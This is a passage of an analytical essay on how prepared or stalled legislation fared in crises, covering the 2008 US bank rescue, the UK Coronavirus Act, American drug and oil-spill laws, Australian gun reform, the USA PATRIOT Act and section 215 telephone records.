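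In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass". Its main plan was for the Treasury to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. It also listed alternatives, including putting government capital directly into the banks. The plan required a new law, but the Treasury did not ask Congress for one that spring.

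Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a proposal about three pages long. It would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on mortgage assets and barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress dropped the bar on court review, arranged to release the money in stages and created bodies to oversee the spending. The House of Representatives still voted the bill down on 29 September. A longer version became law on 3 October.

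Within two weeks the Treasury changed its plan and announced that it would buy shares in the banks themselves. It didn't need to ask Congress again because the law also let it buy other kinds of financial instrument if the Treasury secretary judged this necessary for financial stability. The broad wording let officials correct course during the panic, but it also let them carry out a different programme from the one legislators had voted for.

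The memo helped with this correction because officials had already thought about injecting capital, but it helped much less with the legislation. The Treasury had five months between the memo and the failure of Lehman, yet it then sent Congress only a request for money and discretion. Writing the limits in advance might have saved some of the thirteen days between the proposal and the law, though many of those who voted no in September opposed any bank rescue, and better drafting would not have changed their minds.

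### The Coronavirus Act 2020

In October 2016 the British government held a three-day influenza pandemic exercise called Cygnus. The UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* describes it as a test of the response across government. The final report found that the country could not yet cope with a severe pandemic. Local councils would have had to run much of the response, but *Lloyd*, a news story by Peters for a local-government magazine, reports evidence that central government kept the lessons from them.

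Officials at the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit, then led work on a bill for use in a severe influenza pandemic. Parts of their thinking were older than Cygnus, because the papers mention proposals from 2011 for coping with a shortage of mental-health staff. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is a draft dated 21 January 2020, before the pandemic had reached Britain. It has 22 clauses, and most of them would have helped public services keep going while many people were ill or dying. They covered, among other things:

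- emergency registration of nurses and other health workers
- insurance against negligence claims for staff doing unfamiliar work
- simpler paperwork for deaths and cremations
- fewer duties for councils to assess people's care needs
- closing schools and nurseries
- early release of prisoners

None of the clause titles mentions public gatherings or people who might be infectious.

The government used this draft as the basis for its coronavirus law. According to a briefing later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials accepted that the two diseases were medically different but thought a widespread outbreak of either would call for much the same legislation. *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office paper of 9 March (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), says officials then asked each department whether it now needed any of the measures it had earlier rejected, and what else this virus might require.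 They left out anything a department could do under existing law.

Some of the resulting additions had already been drafted for other purposes. The food ministry asked for a power to demand information from food companies. Officials had drafted that clause for Operation Yellowhammer, the government's plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, and it could be reused because supermarkets might run short of food in either emergency.

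Ministers had a draft to work from, but on 9 March they still had not settled the bill's content. The Department of Health and Social Care explained the plan to the public in *Coronavirus bill* (2020) on 17 March. The government introduced the bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March after four sitting days, including the day it was introduced. By then it had grown to 102 sections and 29 schedules, according to Sinclair, a legal commentator. She also reports that a House of Lords committee found that some powers, including those to postpone elections, had no stated link to coronavirus or any other health emergency.

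Parliament argued mainly about the sunset clause. Hammond and Sweeney's paper proposed that the Act expire after two years, with ministers able to suspend individual powers and revive them if another wave came. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Covid-19 pressure points UK coronavirus bill* (2020) describes a cross-party amendment to cut the first period to six months. Ministers kept the two years but agreed to let the House of Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary powers should continue.

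Most of those powers expired in March 2022, but not all of them did. The Act let coroners hold inquests into suspected COVID-19 deaths without a jury, and the UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022) records that ministers extended this power until a permanent law could replace it.

### The powers that Britain used

The Act had little to do with the stay-at-home orders, the measure that people in Britain remember best. Swinson (2023), the senior health official responsible for much of the COVID-19 legislation, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the powers to restrict daily life came largely from older public health laws. In England and Wales, the relevant law was the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had updated in 2008. Ministers used it to issue the stay-at-home orders, mostly through an emergency procedure that lets regulations take effect before Parliament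 approves them.

The most consequential legal preparation for the pandemic was a general law that had been in force for decades. The coronavirus bill filled gaps around it, some of which were real. For example, retired nurses and doctors risked losing their pensions if they came back to work, and changing the pension rules in the ordinary way would have required a public consultation that officials had no time to hold. Officials added a clause to the bill to suspend the rules.

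The Act's powers to direct and detain people who might be infectious, which also seem to have been added after the January draft, worked out worse. The Independent's *All 270 charges brought under Coronavirus Act wrongful, official review finds* explains that the government drew up these powers early in March 2020, when the threat still seemed to come mainly from abroad. Within weeks the virus had spread across the country, and police sometimes used the wrong law when charging people for being outdoors.

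The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, went back over the cases. Its first review, which Scottish Legal News' *England* reported, found that police or prosecutors had brought all 44 charges under the Act wrongly, because nothing showed that the defendants were potentially infectious. Of the 187 charges under the separate health regulations, 12 were wrong. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* give the totals from March 2020 to August 2021:

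| | Coronavirus Act | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Finished cases | 295 | 2,098 |
| Wrongly charged | 295 (100%) | 445 (21%) |
| Wrongly charged cases that prosecutors withdrew | 240 | 349 |

The two error rates are not strictly comparable, because the prosecutors checked every case under the Act but checked by hand only those cases under the regulations in which the defendant had pleaded not guilty. Even so, all 295 prosecutions under the Act were mistakes. A spokesperson told The Independent that in the Act's first year there had been no case of a potentially infectious person refusing a lawful instruction, which was the situation the offence was meant for. The power may still have persuaded some people to obey.

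The clause was written during the rushed part of the work, so it would be unfair to blame these mistakes on drafting in advance. They are better evidence of what happens when officials add new crimes to an emergency bill within weeks and police enforce them at once.

### Planning for the wrong disease

The more serious criticism is that the planning behind the bill concentrated on influenza. Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, concluded in her first report in July 2024 that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as Ben Ireland (2024) reports in *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*.

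The influenza bill was a sound legal text built on a wrong assumption, that the disease would spread whatever the government did and public services would have to cope with the peak. Hammond and Sweeney wrote on 9 March that many of the measures belonged to the "mitigate" phase of the response, when hospitals would be full. Two weeks later the government decided to suppress the virus by keeping people apart, using the 1984 Act. Officials were broadly right that an outbreak of either disease would need similar laws for staffing and burials, but the draft could not settle the strategic question of whether to let the virus spread.

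Having plans may have slowed the government's response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* says that all four UK governments failed to see the scale of the threat in early 2020, and that misleading assurances about the country's preparedness made this worse. A minister who hears that a bill and a plan exist has less reason to ask hard questions. The calculation of what a ready draft is worth left out this drawback. The Inquiry was criticising confidence in the country's preparations as a whole, though, and nothing suggests that the bill itself caused the delay.

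Secrecy made the plans harder to test. On 4 March ministers agreed to let officials consult trusted outsiders in confidence. Five days later, the officials working on insurance for health workers had still not discussed claims handling with the bodies that would be responsible for it, because doing so would have revealed the clause. Keeping a bill secret avoids early opposition, but it also prevents the people who would implement it from pointing out its faults.

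A committee of MPs also thought Parliament could have had more time. According to a UK Parliament summary of its findings, the government might have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law with stronger safeguards, as a stopgap while Parliament examined the coronavirus bill properly. The committee wanted any future emergency law to have equivalent safeguards, such as regular renewal.

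### What the preparation supplied

| | 1933 | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ready beforehand** | A 1908 law to copy; experienced Treasury officials | A memo setting out options | A 22-clause influenza bill |
| **Main drafters** | Incoming and outgoing Treasury officials, with Roosevelt's advisers | Treasury staff, then Congress | Health department and Cabinet Office |
| **Days from event to law** | 23 from Michigan's closure; 4 from the national closure | 18 from Lehman's failure | 14 from the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic |
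| **Days from formal proposal to law** | Less than 1 | 13 | 6 |
| **Late changes** | A promise to cover the Reserve Banks' losses | Oversight, payment in stages, court review | Powers over infectious people; votes every six months |
| **What officials relied on most** | An implied guarantee of deposits | Government capital in banks | Lockdown rules under a 1984 law |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The British government took 64 days to produce its law, counting from the January draft of the influenza bill, and that was long enough to write a fair amount from scratch. Preparation probably saved it weeks of work on matters such as death certificates and the separate legal systems of Scotland and Northern Ireland. These technical questions attract little political opposition, and a tired official is likely to get them wrong.

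How fast a bill passed depended much more on who controlled the legislature. The law of 1933 was the quickest because a newly elected president had the power to act and the support of a frightened Congress. Hoover had much of the same expertise available a month earlier but could not use it. Britain's government had a large majority and arranged a fast timetable with the opposition. In 2008 the American Treasury served an unpopular president a few weeks before an election, and the House rejected its bill in the first vote. The 1933 and 2008 cases fit the claim that officials in a hurry turn to ideas they already have, but they do not support the hope that having a text ready will win votes for it.

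Preparation was least reliable at predicting what the crisis would be. The US Treasury first targeted mortgage assets in 2008, and British planners assumed until early 2020 that a pandemic would be influenza. The Americans recovered more easily because their law let them change tools, and the British because they could use an older, broader law. Broad powers therefore help officials who have misjudged a crisis. They also help officials who want to do something Parliament or Congress would have refused, so they need other limits, such as expiry dates, regular votes and access to the courts. The Treasury's three-page proposal would have barred court review, which shows what officials may ask for when they write those limits themselves in a panic.

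In its pandemic strategy of March 2026, Britain promised a new "All Pandemic Hazards Bill". The Department of Health and Social Care's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes the bill as a set of legislative options, ready to review and introduce, for a range of pathogens. This corrects the earlier narrow focus on influenza, but it is unclear whether the people who would have to use the law, including police officers and local councils, will see the bill before the next pandemic.

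## Stalled reforms that passed after a disaster

A stalled bill lacks a majority or a way past whoever is blocking it. In the five cases here, a disaster seems to have provided whichever was missing.

### The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938

American law on medicines dated from 1906 and did not prohibit harmful drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop the sale of a lethal medicine that matched its declared strength and carried an honest label. To act against a worthless cure, the FDA had to prove that the seller's claims were fraudulent as well as false.

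In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had a group of officials and outside lawyers write a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* gives the fullest account of what followed. Cavers was one of the lawyers who wrote the first draft, and he admits that he is biased.

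The bill would have banned dangerous drugs, regulated cosmetics and put advertising under the FDA. It had opponents in nearly every congressional district:

- **Makers of patent medicines** wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misleadingly labelled product in many places at once.
- **Publishers** feared losing advertising. The New York Times put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.
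- **Apple growers** objected to binding limits on the lead and arsenic left on fruit by insecticides.
- **The Federal Trade Commission**, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep that job for itself.

Copeland repeatedly made concessions. The Senate passed a version in 1935 after voting 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. The House passed its own version in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on who should control advertising, and the bill failed. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

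That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. Its pharmacist checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers puts the deaths at between 73 and something over 90, while *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the FDA's magazine, gives more than 100. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons on the market. It had legal grounds to do so only because an "elixir" must contain alcohol and this one did not.

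The bill before Congress might well not have prevented these deaths, as Cavers concedes even of the original 1933 version. It would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug, but only once the drug was on sale. Copeland therefore introduced a short separate bill that banned interstate sales of any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found it not unsafe. A House committee added a fuller version to the main bill. Under the final text, a company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods, and could start selling after 60 days unless the government refused or asked for more time.

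The part of the Act that dealt with the disaster was new, and Congress attached it to a much longer text that had taken five years to negotiate. The reformers had not dared to request such a provision. Cavers writes that a licensing system would have been politically impossible in 1933, and he doubted that the science was ready for one. But the FDA had wanted authority to approve drugs for some time before 1937, according to a review in the magazine Asterisk of *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency. Both accounts could be true if the agency wanted more than it thought Congress would accept.

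The bill's opponents kept much of their influence after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress passed a separate law that settled the advertising dispute in the Federal Trade Commission's favour. The apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a provision letting any one of more than 80 federal district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said he would rather keep the old law than accept this. The House passed the bill with the provision on 1 June, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June, about eight months after the deaths.

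It is unclear how much of the Act depended on the disaster. The FDA's own history credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Ballentine claims only that the deaths hastened the end of a debate that was mostly over by 1937. Cavers thought that throughout the five years there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed", and that the real fight was over how strong it would be. The safety review before sale is the provision most clearly due to the deaths. Without them, the rest might have passed a year or two later, perhaps in a weaker form.

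### The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962

The next big change to American drug law began as a response to high prices. Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings in 1959. According to an FDA anniversary article, he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising was misleading them. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, says that his original bill aimed to lower prices and increase government control of the industry, and that it lacked support in the Senate. The bill also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 it was in serious trouble.

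Meanwhile a sedative called thalidomide had caused a wave of birth defects, mostly in Europe. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had declined to approve it. Kefauver's subcommittee gave her story to Morton Mintz of The Washington Post, who published it in July. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls this "a carefully timed leak". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, Congress passed a revised bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

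The new law's best-known provision, proof of efficacy, did not directly address what had gone wrong. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that efficacy was never an issue with thalidomide. The drug was a sedative, and the complaint against it was that it damaged fetuses. A company could have run excellent trials showing that thalidomide helped patients sleep, satisfied the new efficacy rule, and still have harmed thousands of children. The FDA had already been able to refuse a drug as unsafe since 1938, and Kelsey had used that power successfully.

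The gap in the existing law was in its oversight of clinical trials. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in a trial that nobody regulated. A company could send an unapproved drug to doctors for research as long as it labelled the drug as experimental and the doctors were qualified. Other parts of the new law addressed this gap much more directly than the efficacy rule did.

| Provision | Would it have helped with thalidomide? |
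|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | Not directly |
| The FDA must approve a drug before sale, and has 180 days to decide; previously a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 | Somewhat. Kelsey kept the drug off the market without it, but a slower or less stubborn reviewer might not have |
| The FDA regulates clinical research | Yes. Patients in the United States received the drug through research |
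| Companies must keep records of harmful effects and report them promptly | Probably, by revealing the pattern sooner |
| Measures to increase price competition | No, and Congress removed most of them |

The thalidomide disaster had little to do with drug prices or efficacy, but it helped Kefauver get a rule on efficacy. He lost most of what he had originally wanted on prices.

The efficacy rule can still be defended on other grounds. A doctor cannot judge whether a drug's risks are worth taking without knowing whether it works, and trials large enough to show a benefit may also reveal some harms. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, treat the power to demand proof of efficacy as a foundation of modern drug regulation. Asterisk's reviewer, who used to work at the FDA, credits the agency's demands with making randomised trials standard in the industry.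 The reviewer also agrees, with qualifications, that FDA reviews have delayed useful drugs and that its efficacy standards have made development needlessly expensive. Thalidomide was not evidence for either side, since the legislators it frightened were responding to birth defects when they settled a question about ineffective drugs that they had been debating for other reasons.

### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

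Congress had argued about compensation for oil spills since 1975. Walter Jones, a congressman from North Carolina, was one of the bill's sixteen original sponsors, only three of whom were still leading the effort by 1989. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Jones (1989) recounts with some exasperation that the House passed the bill in five Congresses and the Senate passed a version twice, but it never became law.

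The existing rules were inadequate. Federal clean-up law generally limited a ship's liability to $150 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's size), and the main federal clean-up fund held $7.3 million in June 1989. Jones wanted the oil industry to pay for a much larger fund, which would compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill.

The main obstacle was a disagreement among supporters of a law over whether it should override state laws. Jones and most of his House colleagues wanted a single national system to replace overlapping state funds and liability laws. In 1986 the Senate instead passed a bill by George Mitchell of Maine that left state laws alone, and neither chamber would give way. The Reagan administration's opposition from 1981 to 1984 was a further obstacle.

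Earlier large spills had not broken the deadlock. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed the bill the following September by 322 to 59, but the Senate passed its version only ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and the Mexican well Ixtoc I leaked at least 125 million in 1979 and 1980.

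Then buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, drew attention away from oil. Sponsors tried to attach the oil provisions to the waste clean-up bill that Congress passed in 1980, but negotiators removed them. The waste law became known as "Superfund", which had been the oil bill's nickname.

Congress enacted one part of the reform early, in 1986: a tax of 1.3 cents per barrel to pay for the oil fund, which it had not yet created. The tax would start only if Congress passed the rest of the scheme by September 1987, a deadline it later extended to the end of 1990.

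Jones introduced his latest oil spill bill on 16 March 1989, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Eight days later, the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Mitchell introduced a Senate bill on 4 April. Three more spills that summer, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas, used up much of the remaining clean-up money.

Even so, the old dispute continued. In June 1989 Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 for his plan to override state liability laws, but the full House rejected that approach in November (Los Angeles Times, *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*). Both chambers had now passed a bill, but seven months later negotiators had made little progress (Crow, 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*). The Texas Observer (1990) blamed the shipping and oil industries, which opposed requiring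 double hulls on tankers and wanted Congress to override the stricter state laws. During the negotiations, the tanker Mega Borg burned and leaked oil off Galveston.

President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, just under 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, rounds this up to 18 months and notes that both parties, the industry and environmental groups had all agreed on the need for a law. Perhaps that agreement gave them less reason to compromise, since each side expected a bill to pass and could hold out for its own version with little risk.

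The Act took its compensation fund and basic system of liability from the earlier bills but increased the sums. The 1976 version proposed a fund of $200 million; the 1989 version allowed $1 billion for each spill. A 1987 bill had capped a tanker's liability at $60 million. The Act set the limit for large tankers at $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever is greater, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, so a tanker of 100,000 gross tons would face a limit of $120 million. Cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez cost more than $2 billion in the first two years.

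The law went beyond the earlier compensation bills by requiring double hulls and stronger preparations for responding to spills. It also let states keep their right to impose stricter liability. Disagreement over that right had held up the legislation, and Jones got his law after 15 years only by conceding the point.

### Australian gun laws and the Department of Homeland Security

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal, state and territory police ministers reached the National Firearms Agreement. They agreed to ban most civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register all firearms and require every owner to show a genuine reason for having one. The federal government bought back the newly banned guns with money from a temporary tax.

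Experts had already proposed much of this. After two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987, Australian governments set up a National Committee on Violence, which in 1990 recommended stricter and more uniform gun laws. But the states control most gun law, and several did not register rifles and shotguns. A national system needed every state to take part, so any one of them could block it.

The shooting made refusing reform much harder to defend, but political conditions were also unusually favourable. John Howard, a conservative, had become prime minister eight weeks earlier with a large majority. He was willing to anger rural voters who normally supported his coalition, and the Labor opposition backed him. Ministers agreed on the policy in 12 days, but the states needed many months to pass and implement their own laws.

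The Department of Homeland Security took much longer to create. In early 2001 a bipartisan commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of attacks on American soil. It recommended merging the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new agency. Congressman Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency that March, but the bill made no progress. Such reorganisations threaten the departments that would lose staff and the congressional committees that oversee them.

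After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush preferred a small co-ordinating office in the White House to a full homeland security department. He proposed a department only in June 2002, when Democratic senators already had their own bill. The Senate argued for months about job protections for the department's employees and passed the law only after the November elections. Bush signed it on 25 November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks.

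The merger of border and emergency agencies came from the commission's plan, but the final department was far bigger, with all or part of 22 agencies. The reorganisation may have improved border security or disaster relief, but like the efficacy rule, it did not mainly address the problem the disaster had exposed. The official inquiry into the attacks later put great weight on the CIA and the FBI's failure to share what they knew. Both agencies stayed outside the new department, so the reorganisation left their relationship, which drew the most criticism, largely to other reforms.

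### How an event revives a bill

| Reform | Proposal public by | From event to enactment | Already proposed | Added after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1933 | About 8 months | Ban on dangerous drugs, control of cosmetics, stricter labelling | Safety review before sale |
| Kefauver-Harris amendments | 1961 | Under 3 months from the news story | Proof of efficacy | Tighter control of experimental drugs |
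| Oil Pollution Act | 1975 | Just under 17 months | Industry-funded compensation, higher liability | Double hulls, stronger response planning |
| National Firearms Agreement | 1990 | 12 days to agreement, many months to state laws | Stricter, more uniform licensing | National buyback |
| Department of Homeland Security | Early 2001 | Just over 14 months | Merger of border and emergency agencies | Many more agencies |

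In the standard account among scholars of regulation, such laws come about when a dramatic event stirs up the public and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this the tragedy narrative. But Asterisk reports Carpenter's view that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main cause of the reforms in 1938 and 1962, because they shaped how people understood each crisis.

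The elixir deaths are his best example. Newspapers gave them limited coverage, and on this account most of the victims were Black men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with the Department of Agriculture's help, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. The FDA, however, says in its own history that many of the victims were children. In 1962, too, someone had to connect the event with the bill, since a drug never sold in the United States was not obviously a reason to change American law.

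A sponsor who already has a bill can quickly connect it to a disaster. Copeland put his extra drug-safety bill before Congress within weeks of the deaths, and Mitchell introduced his oil bill 11 days after the spill. Both already had expert advice and colleagues who knew the subject.

Earlier hearings and negotiations also leave less to settle. By 1938 members of Congress had argued for years over how to define a false label, so they could concentrate on the few questions still open. This helps explain how a long and technical Act could pass within months of a disaster it was not originally written to address. The new safety clause could be drafted quickly because it was short and the rest of the Act was already written.

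The most important effect of a disaster is that opponents can no longer stop a law from passing. For years they had done so by keeping a bill in committee, running out the session or refusing to settle differences between the two chambers, and nobody had to vote openly against safer medicines. After a disaster, people notice the delay and look for someone to blame. But opponents can still bargain over what the law contains. For example, the Federal Trade Commission kept control of advertising, drug companies escaped most of Kefauver's price measures, and shipowners kept a cap on their liability.

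These cases suggest that, in a future crisis, a stalled bill is more useful as a way to get provisions passed than as a complete response. In 1938, the bill's sponsors added a new clause that addressed the disaster, while in 1962 the disaster helped pass an old clause that did not address it. Having a bill already drafted makes both easier, and frightened legislators may not check carefully whether a clause addresses the disaster.

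### Cases chosen for their endings

These five reforms are well known because they passed, so they cannot show how often stalled bills pass after a disaster. Anyone who looks only at successes will find a sponsor, a draft and a defeated opponent in each, even if most sponsors with good drafts fail. In the United States, for example, gun bills have failed after shootings much like the one at Port Arthur.

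The oil bill offers a partial check because Jones recorded its failures. Congress had a version of the bill pending at the time of the Argo Merchant, Amoco Cadiz and Ixtoc I spills, or returned to one soon after. None of those spills led to the comprehensive law, but the Exxon Valdez spill did. Four spills are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they were not equally likely to move Congress. Two were off foreign coasts and the Argo Merchant was in international waters, while the Exxon Valdez polluted Alaska. Still, the earlier failures show that a big spill and a ready bill were not enough for more than a decade, which someone looking only at 1989 would miss.

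*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article about lawmaking after crises, describes environmental crisis followed by legislation, and sometimes overreaction, as a familiar pattern. Its examples include the waste clean-up law passed after Love Canal and a law on public access to chemical hazard information passed after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. A list made by starting with laws and tracing their causes will nearly always show this pattern, because it leaves out disasters that changed nothing.

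Some of these reforms might have passed without a disaster. Cavers expected some food and drug law to pass eventually, and the dormant oil tax suggests that Congress had not given up on a compensation fund. Kefauver's bill and the homeland security agency had much weaker prospects, so the disaster probably made more difference in those two cases. They were also the two in which the main reform had the least to do with the failure that had alarmed people.

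## Prepared measures that proved too broad or too hasty

A ready-made measure can make the response to a crisis worse. Legislators may pass a law that is much broader than the event that prompted it, or that has little to do with it. They may also grant emergency powers and never revoke them. Officials wrote some of the worst provisions in a hurry, so these faults can't all be blamed on advance preparation.

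### Surveillance powers that Congress had refused

In April 1995 an American extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress considered giving investigators wider powers but rejected several of them. On 26 May, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed extending emergency wiretaps, which investigators can start before a judge approves them, to terrorism cases (Congressional Record, 1995). The Senate set his amendment aside in a largely party-line vote, and John Ashcroft, then a Republican senator, voted against Lieberman. By 2001 Ashcroft was attorney general and wanted far broader powers, as Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, reminded colleagues (*The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001*, Congressional Record, 2001).

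The House was more hostile. According to the vote database Voteview, it voted 246 to 171 on 13 March 1996 for an amendment that removed most of the new federal powers from an antiterrorism bill. It then passed the rest of the bill by 229 to 191. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Crime Bill Rid of Antiterrorism Provisions* reports that gun-rights groups had lobbied for the amendment, and that many of its supporters distrusted federal agents after the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco.

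The law that Clinton signed that April also lacked roving wiretaps, RCR Wireless' *Anti-Terrorism Legislation Including Wiretap Provision Passed* notes. Roving wiretaps follow a suspect from phone to phone, so investigators do not need a new court order for each one. After a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics in July, the House passed another antiterrorism bill and again left them out, RCR Wireless reported.

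### The USA PATRIOT Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress his anti-terrorism bill on 19 September 2001, eight days after the September 11 attacks, and wanted it passed by 21 September. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin cast the only Senate vote against the final version, the USA PATRIOT Act. In his *Statement Of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold On The Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001), he complained that officials had drafted some powers in haste and taken others from an FBI "wish list" that Congress had already rejected.

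Congress missed the two-day deadline but still skipped much of its usual scrutiny. Leahy's committee questioned Ashcroft for an hour and three-quarters, not long enough for every member to ask a question. Senate leaders then bypassed the committee stage, where members normally amend a bill line by line. Leahy also accused the administration of going back on a deal within two days of making it.

The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 on 24 October (Voteview), and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day (Senate Democrats' vote record). President Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

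Five weeks of negotiation removed some of the most extreme proposals. One would have let American courts use evidence from foreign wiretaps that would have been illegal in the United States. Another would have let prosecutors freeze a suspect's assets before conviction, even if the assets had nothing to do with the alleged crime. Feingold said the Justice Department had wanted this power for years and was using the emergency to get it. Librarians had lobbied against the bill, and the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* still called the final Act "only modestly changed" from Ashcroft's proposal.

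Much of the Act was reasonable, and even Feingold supported many of its provisions. It let the FBI seize voicemail with a warrant, for example, and sped up the hiring of translators. Leahy told reporters that it had closed gaps in the law, according to Salon (2001). It also helped intelligence officers and criminal investigators work together, and the lack of such co-operation had hampered the FBI before the attacks.

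Other provisions applied well beyond the event that prompted the Act. The Act let agents in any federal criminal investigation, including tax and drugs cases, search a home secretly and tell the owner later if they had reasonable cause to think that earlier notice might seriously jeopardise the investigation. It also let the government demand business records, including medical and library records, about people who were not suspected of anything, if the records were sought for a terrorism or espionage investigation. Feingold warned that this would allow fishing expeditions.

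### Section 215 and the telephone records

The power to obtain business records came from section 215, which amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The 1978 act had set up a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign spies and terrorists. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that section 215 let the government seek "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard it had to meet.

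In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that phone companies were giving records of nearly all their customers' calls to the agency, under a court order that judges renewed about every 90 days. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the NSA searched telephone records. An analyst started with one number, after a designated official had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step beyond that. If each number had 100 contacts, the search could reach up to a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). The NSA kept the records for five years.

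The Board, an independent bipartisan agency with access to classified evidence, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Its other leads mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. All five members agreed that the programme had not proved useful in finding unknown terrorists or plots (EPIC, *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program*, 2014).

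A majority of the board also concluded that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The law covered records relevant to an investigation, and records of every call in the country could be relevant only if "relevant" had no limits. It also gave the power to obtain records to the FBI, not the NSA. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*, which collects press reports, notes that two members disagreed that the programme was illegal.

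The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and moved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act only in May 2006. A narrower law might not have stopped the programme at the start, but the Act's broad wording helped the government's lawyers when they later sought a court's approval. In 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restricted the collection of telephone records and ended the bulk programme.

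### The Iraq war

The decision to invade Iraq is the clearest case of officials using a crisis to carry out an unrelated plan. From 1997 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, campaigned for the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made his removal official policy but did not authorise an invasion. Several of the campaign's supporters took senior posts under George W. Bush, who had called for a "humble" foreign policy as a candidate. Before September 2001 these supporters were one faction among several and had little chance of getting the war they wanted.

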